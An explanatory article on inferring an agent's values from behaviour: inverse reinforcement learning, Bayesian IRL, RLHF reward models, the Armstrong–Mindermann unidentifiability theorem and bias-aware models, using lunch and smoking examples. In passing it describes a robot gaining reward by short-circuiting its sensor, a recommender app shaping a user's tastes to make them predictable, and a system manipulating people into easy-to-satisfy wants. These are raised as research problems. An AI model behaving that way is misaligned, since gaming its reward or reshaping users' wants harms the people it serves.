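# Inferring an agent's values from its behaviour when those values may vary or change

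## How values are inferred from behaviour, and how they can vary

Value inference is the attempt to work out an agent's values, meaning whatever it cares about, from what it does. The agent may be a commuter choosing a route, a mouse in a maze or a person judging two answers from a chatbot. Different methods represent values in different forms, such as a number for each outcome, a ranking or a set of weights. Since the 1980s, economists have inferred values by fitting models to people's decisions over time. Machine-learning researchers took up the same problem more than a decade later.

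Most standard methods assume that the agent has one set of values and keeps it. People may not be like that. They want different things when tired, revise their moral judgements, and pick up tastes from the services that recommend things to them. A method allows for flexible values if it does not fix the agent's values in advance, and there is more than one way to do this. Such methods usually change one part of a standard method, so the standard methods need to be explained first.

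### Lunch as a decision problem

An office worker who eats in the same canteen every day can take one of two actions, choosing the salad or choosing the burger. The state is everything about her situation that bears on the choice, such as the menu, how hungry she is, and whether a long meeting follows. Each action changes the chances of what comes next. A burger, for example, makes a drowsy afternoon likely. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is for her. Together these make up a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives her action in each state, such as "salad, unless I went running this morning".

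An agent in an MDP looks ahead. The value of an action, usually written Q, is its immediate reward plus the value of what it leads to, shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) is the value of being there. Suppose the immediate reward is 3 for eating the burger and 2 for eating the salad. The burger leads to a drowsy afternoon worth 0, the salad leads to an alert one worth 2, and γ is 0.9. Then the salad has a Q-value of 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 and the burger has 3, so she takes the salad although she enjoys the burger more.

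### Running the problem backwards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) poses the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process (MDP). The observer knows the states, the actions and how the world responds, but not the rewards. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a known reward to good behaviour.

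Rawat and Rust (2026) survey economists' and machine-learning methods side by side in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write that Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how humans and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward function to pursue. Giving the agent a reward function works better than having it copy the observed policy, because a copy fails when circumstances change. If the canteen starts serving soup, the rule "salad, unless I went running" gives no guidance about soup, but a reward function over taste, fullness and drowsiness does.

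The trouble is that many reward functions fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central theorem. If R lists the reward of every state, a policy π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

where P_π and P_a are the tables of transition chances under the policy and under the action. In words: from no state would the agent gain by taking action a once and then going back to its usual policy. These conditions are linear inequalities, so they mark out a whole region of reward functions and not a point. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. The region always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since an agent that cares about nothing may do anything at all. Their remedy was a heuristic: within the region, pick a reward function that separates the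 observed policy as widely as possible from the inferior ones.

This matters because two reward functions that fit everything an agent has done so far can predict different choices in a new situation. In the lunch example, an observer could credit the office worker with a reward of 3.8 for salad, 3 for burgers and no interest in her afternoons, which would explain her choice perfectly. If the canteen then serves strong coffee that prevents the drowsiness, the burger is worth 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 on the original numbers and she should switch to it, but on the observer's numbers she should stay with salad.

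### Choices that are only probably the best

Strict optimality is also too brittle for real people. A single burger, on a day when the theory predicts salad, would rule out every reward function that puts salad ahead. The standard repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

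The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always picks the better one. If salad has a Q-value of 3.8 and the alternative has a Q-value of 3, the office worker takes salad on 69% of days when β = 1 and on 98% when β = 5.

Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, reaches almost the same formula by a different argument. As Rawat and Rust explain, the observer describes behaviour by a few features (for a driver, distance, hills and traffic) and totals how much of each the person accumulates. Many policies would produce the same totals, so the observer chooses the most random one, because this adds no assumptions beyond the data. That policy has the Boltzmann form. Its reward is a weighted sum of the features, and its Q-values also allow for the agent's randomness at later steps.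 To find the weights, the algorithm starts from a guess, solves for the policy, calculates the totals it would produce, and raises the weight of any feature that the real person accumulated more of. It repeats these steps until the totals match.

This method predicts people's behaviour well. For taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. Rawat and Rust describe a later Google Maps project as the largest published application of IRL they know of. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

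There is less agreement about what the randomness represents, and the answer affects what a helpful system should do. Suppose a woman usually orders salad but occasionally orders a burger. Economists attribute the burger to information the observer lacks, such as that the salad looked wilted that day, in which case she chose correctly. Much of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) literature treats the burger as a mistake. An assistant that orders her salad every day would be overriding a good choice if the economists are right, and correcting a mistake if they are not. Both interpretations use the same formula, so a good fit to her behaviour can't show which is right.

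Boltzmann choice fits human behaviour well in some cases but not in others. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which it predicted human actions well or supported accurate learning from demonstrations. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people make systematic errors, and anyone using this model would interpret a recurring error as a preference.

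### Weighing many candidate reward functions

Since the data leave many reward functions standing, it is natural to keep them all and give each a probability. This is the proposal of Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from 2007. Start with a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function before any observation. After seeing the agent take actions a₁, a₂ and so on in states s₁, s₂ and so on, update by Bayes' rule:

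$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Each factor in the product is a Boltzmann probability, computed as if R were the true reward. Calculating the sum over all possible reward functions exactly is infeasible, so the algorithm moves randomly through the space of reward functions, spending more time where the posterior probability is higher. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any other model of the agent can replace the Boltzmann formula and yields a different likelihood.

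Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, not experimenting, and that its policy never changes with time or with what it has seen before. The second assumption lets them multiply the probabilities of the observations together, so the order of the observations does not affect the result. Three salads followed by three burgers provide the same evidence as three of each eaten on alternate days.

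### Pairwise choices and human feedback

Often the data are not actions in a world but answers to the question "which of these two is better?" The Bradley-Terry model, much older than IRL, gives each item a score r and sets the chance that someone prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. The probability of choosing an option depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each option has a probability of 0.5, and if one score is higher by 1, that option has a probability of 0.73.

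Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, is based on this model. People see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model gives each response a score, and training adjusts the network until the Bradley-Terry probabilities best match the recorded picks. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. In the basic version, one reward model has to fit every comparison, regardless of who made it or when. If half the raters prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones, the best-fitting scores for short and long answers are equal, which implies indifference to length even though every rater has a preference.

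### Six lunches

The same thing can happen within one person. Suppose the office worker picks salad at three lunches and then burgers at three, with no visible difference between the days. We ignore the afternoons to keep the arithmetic simple. We start with two equally likely hypotheses, "prefers salad" and "prefers burgers". Each gives the favourite a value of 1 and the other dish 0, so with β = 1 she picks her favourite with probability 0.73 and the other dish with probability 0.27.

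Each salad the agent chooses multiplies the observer's odds that it prefers salad by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. If the odds start even, they are about 20 to 1 after three salads. Each burger then divides them by the same factor, so after three burgers they are even again.

A model with one switch, from preferring salad to preferring burgers after the third lunch, does far better:

| Hypothesis | Probability of the six choices |
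|---|---|
| Prefers salad throughout | 0.0076 |
| Prefers burgers throughout | 0.0076 |
| Indifferent throughout | 0.0156 |
| Prefers salad, then burgers | 0.153 |

The switch fits the choices about 20 times better than either strict preference and about 10 times better than indifference. The agent chose each option three times, so indifference fits better than any other fixed preference, strong or weak.

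That comparison favours the switch because it assumes the observer knew in advance which lunch the change would come at. The change could have come after any of the first five lunches and in either direction, which makes ten possible switches. With the prior spread evenly over all ten, the average fit is only about four times better than a strict preference and twice as good as indifference. If changes of taste are also rare, six lunches are far too few to establish one. This penalty for flexibility is needed because more freedom always improves the fit. A model that allows a new preference at every lunch can match any sequence of six, but it cannot predict the seventh.

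Even a long run of data would not rule out another explanation. Perhaps she wanted the healthier lunch all along, and on the third evening she read an article saying that the salad dressing was mostly sugar. Her belief would then have changed while her values stayed the same. With the healthier-seeming dish worth 1 throughout, this explanation gives the six choices exactly the same probability, 0.153. Choices reveal differences between Q-values, and a Q-value combines what the agent wants with what it expects to happen. Rawat and Rust stress that choices alone cannot separate the two. Economists commonly handle this by assuming that people's expectations match the true probabilities, but this assumption fails if the article about the dressing was wrong. In that case, an assistant that concludes "she now likes burgers" serves her the opposite of what she wants.

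### Ambiguities that do no harm

Some differences between reward functions can be ignored because they don't affect behaviour. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every state raises the value of every action by exactly 10, so no choice changes. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best action unchanged. Amin and Singh prove that neither operation changes an optimal agent's behaviour in any possible environment, and they conclude that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same incentives in different units.

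For a Boltzmann agent, doubling all the rewards has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so an observer cannot tell whether the agent has a weak preference and follows it reliably or has a strong one and follows it less reliably. For most purposes this does not matter.

The arbitrary unit of a reward function starts to matter when there is more than one reward function. Suppose the office worker's tastes really did change, and a system is meant to serve her well over the whole year, counting both her earlier and later tastes. Each of the two reward functions has its own arbitrary unit. Doubling the later one changes nothing about her behaviour, but it gives the later taste twice the weight in the total. Amin and Singh's result covers one agent with one reward function, so a method for flexible values needs another way to set the relative weights.

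Other ambiguities, like the one in the coffee example, are harmful from the outset. A worse one appears when the observer does not assume that the agent is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function then fits the behaviour.

### Three ways for values to be flexible

"Flexible" covers three different things, and a method may allow one of them and rule out the others.

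The designer can leave open what the agent wants and let the data narrow a wide range of possibilities. Bayesian IRL does this, as does a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, summarised in the value learning entry on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Dewey's proposal gives an artificial agent a set of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, and has it maximise the expected value across the set. In their basic form, both schemes allow for the observer's uncertainty about a person's values but treat the values themselves as constant.

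Values can also switch with the situation. The office worker may care about health on working days and about pleasure on Fridays. An MDP can represent this with a single reward function that favours salad on Monday and burgers on Friday, provided the state includes the day of the week. The state could in principle include her whole history, but every added detail multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer observations for each. This approach also fails when the observer cannot see what triggers the switch, such as a mood or a private resolution. Some methods therefore give the agent several reward functions and infer which one is active at each moment.

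Finally, values can change over time, so a person may choose differently in the same situation later. The change may be gradual, like the drifting rewards that Ashwood, Jha and Pillow infer for mice in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. The system learning the values may also change them. Suppose the canteen has an app that guesses what she likes and puts it at the top of the menu. After she orders three burgers, it lists burgers first, so she orders more of them and comes to like them more. The app's forecast is then right partly because the app influenced her. Its data can no longer show what she would have wanted without it, and if it is scored on correct forecasts, it does better when her tastes become easy to forecast. LessWrong's entry lists this among the difficulties of value learning, since human values are somewhat changeable and a powerful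 AI could affect them.

### Three questions for every approach

A description of a method has to include both the kind of variation it allows and what it keeps fixed, because every method keeps something fixed. The switching model of the six lunches lets the favourite dish change but fixes the strength of the preference, the value of β and all the office worker's beliefs about food.

The switching model predicts that she will choose a burger at the seventh lunch, and it may well be right. But whether anyone should give her the burger depends on why she changed. She may have changed her mind after careful thought, read a misleading article, or ordered from a menu that pushed burgers. Any of these could have produced the same six choices, so the choices alone don't show whether acting on the inferred values would be desirable.

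Most IRL methods need a model of how the world responds to actions, and many solve the whole decision problem again for each new guess at the rewards. Dividing each of six continuous quantities into ten levels already gives a million states. Inference is harder still when a person's values change, because there are fewer observations for each set of values. The Google Maps project had 110 million trips to learn from, while the canteen example provides only one lunch a day.

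## Why behaviour alone does not fix an agent's values

One lunch a day gives an observer little data, but even unlimited data would not determine what the office worker wants. Suppose the observer already knows her policy perfectly, meaning what she would do on any day, in any mood, with any menu. Watching her for another year would add nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann start from this position, which is far better than any real observer's, and ask whether her values follow from her policy. They conclude that the policy rules out no reward function, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

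### A planner and a reward function

Standard IRL fixes in advance how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann leave that open too. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The planner p is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including the agent's biases and errors. Formally, it takes in a reward function and returns a policy:

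$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only the policy π. A pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, is compatible with π if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly π. Suppose the office worker eats a burger every Friday. Different pairs are compatible with this behaviour. She may enjoy burgers on Fridays and plan well, or she may want to eat healthily all week but give in at the end of it.

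The central theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, including R. An observer can therefore suppose that the office worker wants health, pleasure or even the canteen's bankruptcy, and in each case some planner would produce the same lunch choices from that goal.

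Nothing in a person's behaviour rules out the possibility that her planner ignores its reward function. This is an odd account of a person, but rejecting it requires grounds other than her behaviour.

More varied observations can remove some of the ambiguities in standard IRL. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that if an agent follows the Boltzmann rule, its policy in one environment fits many reward functions, one for each way of assigning values to the states. If the observer also sees the agent in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, they can determine the reward function up to an added constant. The new coffee in the canteen was one such change of environment. However, the proof assumes that the observer knows the planner. If the planner is unknown, new environments do not help, because the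 hypothesis "she does what she does, whatever she wants" fits her behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures how much an agent loses by following policy π when the true reward function is R. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of π:

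$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy π that an assistant might follow,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Under some reward function, the assistant's policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. This bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents with unreliable reward signals. One example is a house robot that gets maximum reward for standing in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as the same kind of corrupted signal.

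The proof scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy that collects a total of G under R collects t − G under the mirror image. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect under R, the policy's regret under R is M − G. The highest total under the mirror image is t − m, so the policy's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever G is, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the largest regret possible under R, choosing the R that maximises it gives the bound.

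Suppose an assistant orders ten lunches for the office worker, and her behaviour is compatible with two reward functions. Either she gets 1 from each salad and 0 from each burger, or the reverse. An assistant that picks one of these functions and maximises it will order ten of the same meal, which risks leaving her with 10 less than the best order would have given her. If it orders five of each, she loses 5 in both cases, and no order can guarantee a smaller loss.

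When several reward functions fit the data, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) recommends choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable of them. This is sensible when other assumptions have already narrowed the candidates. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that, with a rich enough set of candidates, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. This is not a forecast of how much a policy will lose, but it does limit what caution can achieve.

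### Degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three unwelcome pairs that are very short, given the policy. The theorem would matter less if all such pairs were long and contrived.

The indifferent planner returns the policy π whatever the reward function is, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so it produces π from the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action π takes and 0 to any other. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it produces π from −R_π.

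| Pair | What it implies about the office worker | What an assistant maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, R_π | She wants to do exactly what she does | Keep her choices as they are, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | She wants to avoid what she does and fails every time | Stop her from doing whatever she would have done |

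In standard IRL, a zero reward fits any behaviour but predicts nothing. When paired with the indifferent planner, it predicts every lunch exactly. The other two pairs do too, so no test of predictions can distinguish any of the three from a sensible account of her. None of them correctly identifies when she makes mistakes, which is what a helpful assistant most needs to know. The greedy account implies that she never makes one, and the anti-greedy account implies that she makes one at every meal.

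### Why simplicity does not help

Theorems of this type, known as No Free Lunch theorems, are common in machine learning, and the standard way round them is to favour simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, so a learner picks a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Nobody can calculate this in general, so their argument is about simplicity in principle, not about any working system.

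Any compatible pair yields the policy in one short step, which is to run the planner on the reward function, so a pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. A programmer can write each degenerate pair by adding a few lines to the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the shortest compatible pair, and simplicity gives little reason to reject them.

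There is a similar argument about opposites. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If a woman's behaviour fits the description "she wants to be healthy and gives in on Fridays", it also fits "she wants to be unhealthy and plans so badly that she manages it only on Fridays". Written formally, the second description is longer by only two minus signs, one reversing her goal and one reversing her planning. An assistant that chose the wrong description would work against what she wants.

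Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of her, is well above the minimum complexity. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to give the size of this bias for each person and each product. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and the same person may judge differently when the questions come in a different order.

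The conjecture is the weakest step. A complicated sensible pair might still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If the office worker's brain contains something like wants and flawed planning, the shortest program for her behaviour might include both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer because they are built on top of that program. The same reasoning might also imply that simplicity is no help in physics, since a physicist could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and let the laws of nature do nothing. Yet simplicity seems to serve physics well. The cases differ because a physicist who wants only predictions can use any split between laws and initial conditions that predicts well, whereas an assistant needs the right split between wants and errors. But the objection shows that the conjecture needs more support than the difficulty of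 describing human bias. The argument about opposites doesn't need that support, because it holds however the brain works.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, and in some languages the result is false. A language could use the single symbol "0" for the sensible pair and enormous strings for all the others, though its designer would have to know the sensible pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in such a language. It applies to languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as applying a planner to a reward function, putting a minus sign on both, and turning a policy into the reward function R_π. In ordinary languages these take a few lines; the greedy planner is little more than a loop over the possible actions. What makes a language reasonable in general remains an open problem.

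A subtler form of the objection is that small differences in length can matter a great deal. Simplicity priors usually halve the probability for each extra bit, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the negated pair is about a thousand times less likely than the original. But which pair is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. Engineers often state problems as costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. In a language built around costs, the short description of the office worker is a cost function and a planner that minimises it. An assistant that mistook the cost function for her reward would pursue everything she avoids. More data could not correct the error, because both descriptions predict the same lunches.

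Other measures of simplicity don't rule out the degenerate pairs either. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers, but not the indifferent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann also remove the greedy planner's penalty by letting it read the code of the reward function, recognise the policy inside it and run that once. Limiting the complexity of just one component fails because each degenerate pair already has one component that is as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

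### Values that vary freely over time

Armstrong and Mindermann keep the reward function fixed and let the planner vary. Letting the reward function vary over time creates the same problem even if the observer knows that the agent is perfectly rational. Let a_t be whatever the agent did at time t, and set

$$r_t(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent then gets the highest possible reward at every step, so its behaviour was optimal, whatever it was.

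R_π uses the same trick, but because it is a fixed reward function, it can only describe an agent that acts the same way each time a state recurs. If the office worker orders salad on Monday and a burger on Thursday in exactly the same state, an observer using a fixed reward function must conclude that she is indifferent or made an error. If the reward function can change every day, Monday's can favour salad and Thursday's can favour burgers, so the observer never has to conclude that she made an error.

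Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state the equivalent result for agents that follow the Boltzmann rule, and call the problem "highly ill-posed without additional assumptions". Any policy that gives every action some chance, however it changes over time, is optimal for infinitely many time-varying rewards. One of these sets the reward at each moment to the logarithm of the action's probability.

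Behaviour leaves more unknowns when an agent's values can change. With ten states and two actions, a reward function has twenty unknowns and a policy supplies only ten independent numbers, so ten unknowns remain free. If the policy and the reward function both change every day, 300 remain free after thirty days. Even a perfect fit to those days does not help to predict the next one.

A method that allows values to change therefore has to limit how they change, for instance to a few switches or to smooth drift, and it has to assume something about the planner too. These limits make the calculation possible, but they also affect which values the method infers. Suppose the office worker orders a single burger after weeks of salad. A method that lets values change at most once a month will probably treat the burger as a slip, while a method that lets them change daily can treat it as what she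 wanted. We can't tell from her lunches which limit is right.

Economists often restrict the possible rewards by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, for example that skipping lunch is always worth 0. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its predictions for new circumstances may be wrong too.

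How much an observer can learn about an agent's values depends on how strong the observer's assumptions about the agent are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero as it learns, the observer can infer its favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing about how it ranks the others. If the observer instead assumes Boltzmann rationality, the error in the inferred reward function has a guaranteed limit that depends on how often the agent visited each state. But people do not know the exact value of every action, as a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent must.

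### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. "People usually choose what they want" is one, and "a choice that someone regrets was probably a mistake" would be another. Models of particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, also depend on normative assumptions.

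Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he is so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

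Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine reading the program that Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first program suggests that Alice wants money, and the second that she wants Bob. The program is evidence beyond behaviour, but interpreting it also requires a normative assumption, that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stands for that. The problem is harder for human brains, which have no labels. One could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that interpreting those hands already involves many normative assumptions.

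In another of their examples, an advertisement manipulates someone into buying a product. One account is that the buyer is still rational, but the advertisement changed their reward function to favour the product. Another is that the advertisement overrode the buyer's planning without changing the reward function. Both accounts fit the purchase. A system that gives the first account even a small probability may gain by manipulating people into wants that are easy to satisfy. To count this manipulation as harm, the designer has to assume that some influences do not create genuine wants.

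Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. The observer still has to judge when those answers are accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. Armstrong later proposed a way to build one set of values from a person's conflicting preferences.

### Replies and refinements since 2018

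Several papers have carried the argument over to newer kinds of data since Armstrong and Mindermann presented theirs at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to the pairwise comparisons used to train chatbots. It supposes that a rater's choice depends on the difference in reward between two answers, on how much attention the rater pays to that difference, and on a default leaning towards one of them:

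$$\text{log-odds of choosing } i \text{ over } j = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

Suppose the log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over another are β times the difference in their rewards v, plus η, where β is the rater's attention and η is their default. If raters choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. The longer answer may be better by 1, with raters paying full attention (β = 1) and having no default (η = 0). But it may instead be worse by 2, with attention of 0.5 and a default of 2 in favour of length, since 0.5 × (−2) + 2 is also 1. Any set of rewards can fit any set of comparisons if attention and defaults are adjusted to match, so a larger reward model, a Bayesian prior or more comparisons of the same kind cannot recover the rewards on their own. A company training a chatbot on these comparisons therefore can't tell from them whether it is giving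 people better answers or exploiting their habit of choosing longer ones.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce the same complete archive of a person's life, but in which the person prefers different actions. A procedure that uses only the archive chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most 1. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A longer archive of the same kind does not help. The paper adds that the person's preferences can still be learned, but only with information from outside the archive.

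Restricted planners can still be useful. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences and decision errors together to the choices of language models with assigned personas. The joint fit generally predicted new choices better than the assumption that each model acts optimally on its assigned preferences. It also did better than a fit of preferences alone. These results are good evidence for accounting for decision errors, but weaker evidence that the inferred preferences are correct, because negating both the preferences and the planner would have predicted the same choices. The researchers excluded that negated pair by the form they chose for the errors.

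Other writers doubt that there is a true reward function to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) uses Occam's razor to argue against reward functions. It explains behaviour by patterns that people learn from their society, and argues that this needs fewer assumptions than a utility maximiser with a separate utility function for every context. It also objects that revealed-preference methods assume fixed tastes, so they fail when someone moves from rock music to electronic music. That objection does not apply to methods that let values change. And even if the theory predicts people well, an assistant still needs a way to decide which of their learned patterns to support. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that designers should state such commitments openly. Designers could ask a person to make infinitely many comparisons, so choosing which ones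 to ask for already requires a theory of what values are.

The LessWrong essay *Humans aren't agents* makes a similar point with a thermostat. The thermostat normally acts as if it wants the whole house to be at the set temperature. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, it does nothing to unblock them, and now acts as if it cares only about the ground floor. Neither is what it really wants, because "wanting" is just a convenient way to predict its behaviour in a given setting. The essay applies this to people too. Someone who would have eaten fresh fruit in the ancestral environment eats Doritos in this one, and no level of description is the privileged one that shows their true values. A commenter on the essay lists changing wants as a difficulty and suggests adding a time parameter as a simple fix, so that the AI does what the person wants right now. But without a limit on how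 those wants may change, a reward function that favours whatever the person just did will again fit any behaviour.

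## Explaining changed behaviour by bias, false belief or learning

The strictest assumption about how a person's values may change is that they never do. Her behaviour still varies, so the observer has to explain the variation by what she believes, how she plans, or how much she has learned so far. This assumption is attractive for anyone building an assistant because, if a person's lapses come from a bias, the assistant can help her counter it without guessing at new values. But an observer who makes this assumption can never conclude that someone's values have changed.

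Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start from the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A standard IRL method would infer that this person prefers to smoke.

### A planner with false beliefs and temptations

The agent in this model departs from the ideal planner in two ways. First, it may hold false beliefs. It gives each possible state of the world a probability (that a shop is open, say) and updates it by Bayes' rule. Second, it discounts the future hyperbolically, multiplying a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient it is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because it values them at $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, it switches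 and takes the $100, although it likes money as much as before.

Formally, the agent chooses action a in state s, seen from a delay of d steps, with probability

$$P(a \mid s,d) \propto e^{\beta\,EU_{s,d}(a)}, \qquad EU_{s,d}(a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{s',d+1}(a')\right]$$

Here U is the undiscounted reward, β is the reliability from the Boltzmann formula, and s′ and a′ are the state and action that the agent expects next. A Naive agent predicts a′ as if its future self will have its present preferences, so it plans to resist temptation and then gives in. A Sophisticated agent knows that its future self will measure delays from that later moment, so it plans to avoid temptations it would give in to.

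Inference works as in Bayesian IRL, except that the observer infers the agent's rewards, beliefs, impatience, noise and type together. In the resulting joint distribution, a strong taste for something may be likely only if the agent also holds a certain belief.

### The smoker

Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 4 units of pleasure immediately and a cough worth −10 four days later, and k = 1. If he is deciding whether to smoke now, the cough counts for 10/5 = 2, so smoking has a net value of 2. For a cigarette ten days away, the pleasure counts for 4/11 = 0.36 and the cough for 10/15 = 0.67, so he would rather not smoke it. Without discounting, every cigarette leaves him 6 units worse off.

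Compare him with two men who don't discount at all. One simply doesn't mind the cough much, and rates it at −2. The other would rate it at −10 if he knew what it was like, but wrongly expects a mild one worth −2. All three are ahead by 2 if they smoke today, so with β = 1 each does so with probability 0.88, and ten years of daily smoking would not separate them. Other observations would:

| Explanation | Smokes today | Books a non-smoking table for a dinner in ten days | Smokes after learning what the cough is like |
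|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't mind the cough much | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| He discounts hyperbolically | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| He expects a mild cough | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

One booking of the non-smoking table raises the odds of hyperbolic discounting over either alternative almost fivefold. Which explanation is correct matters because an assistant should tell the misinformed man about the cough, help the hyperbolic discounter book such tables, and leave the contented smoker alone.

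### Do people reason this way?

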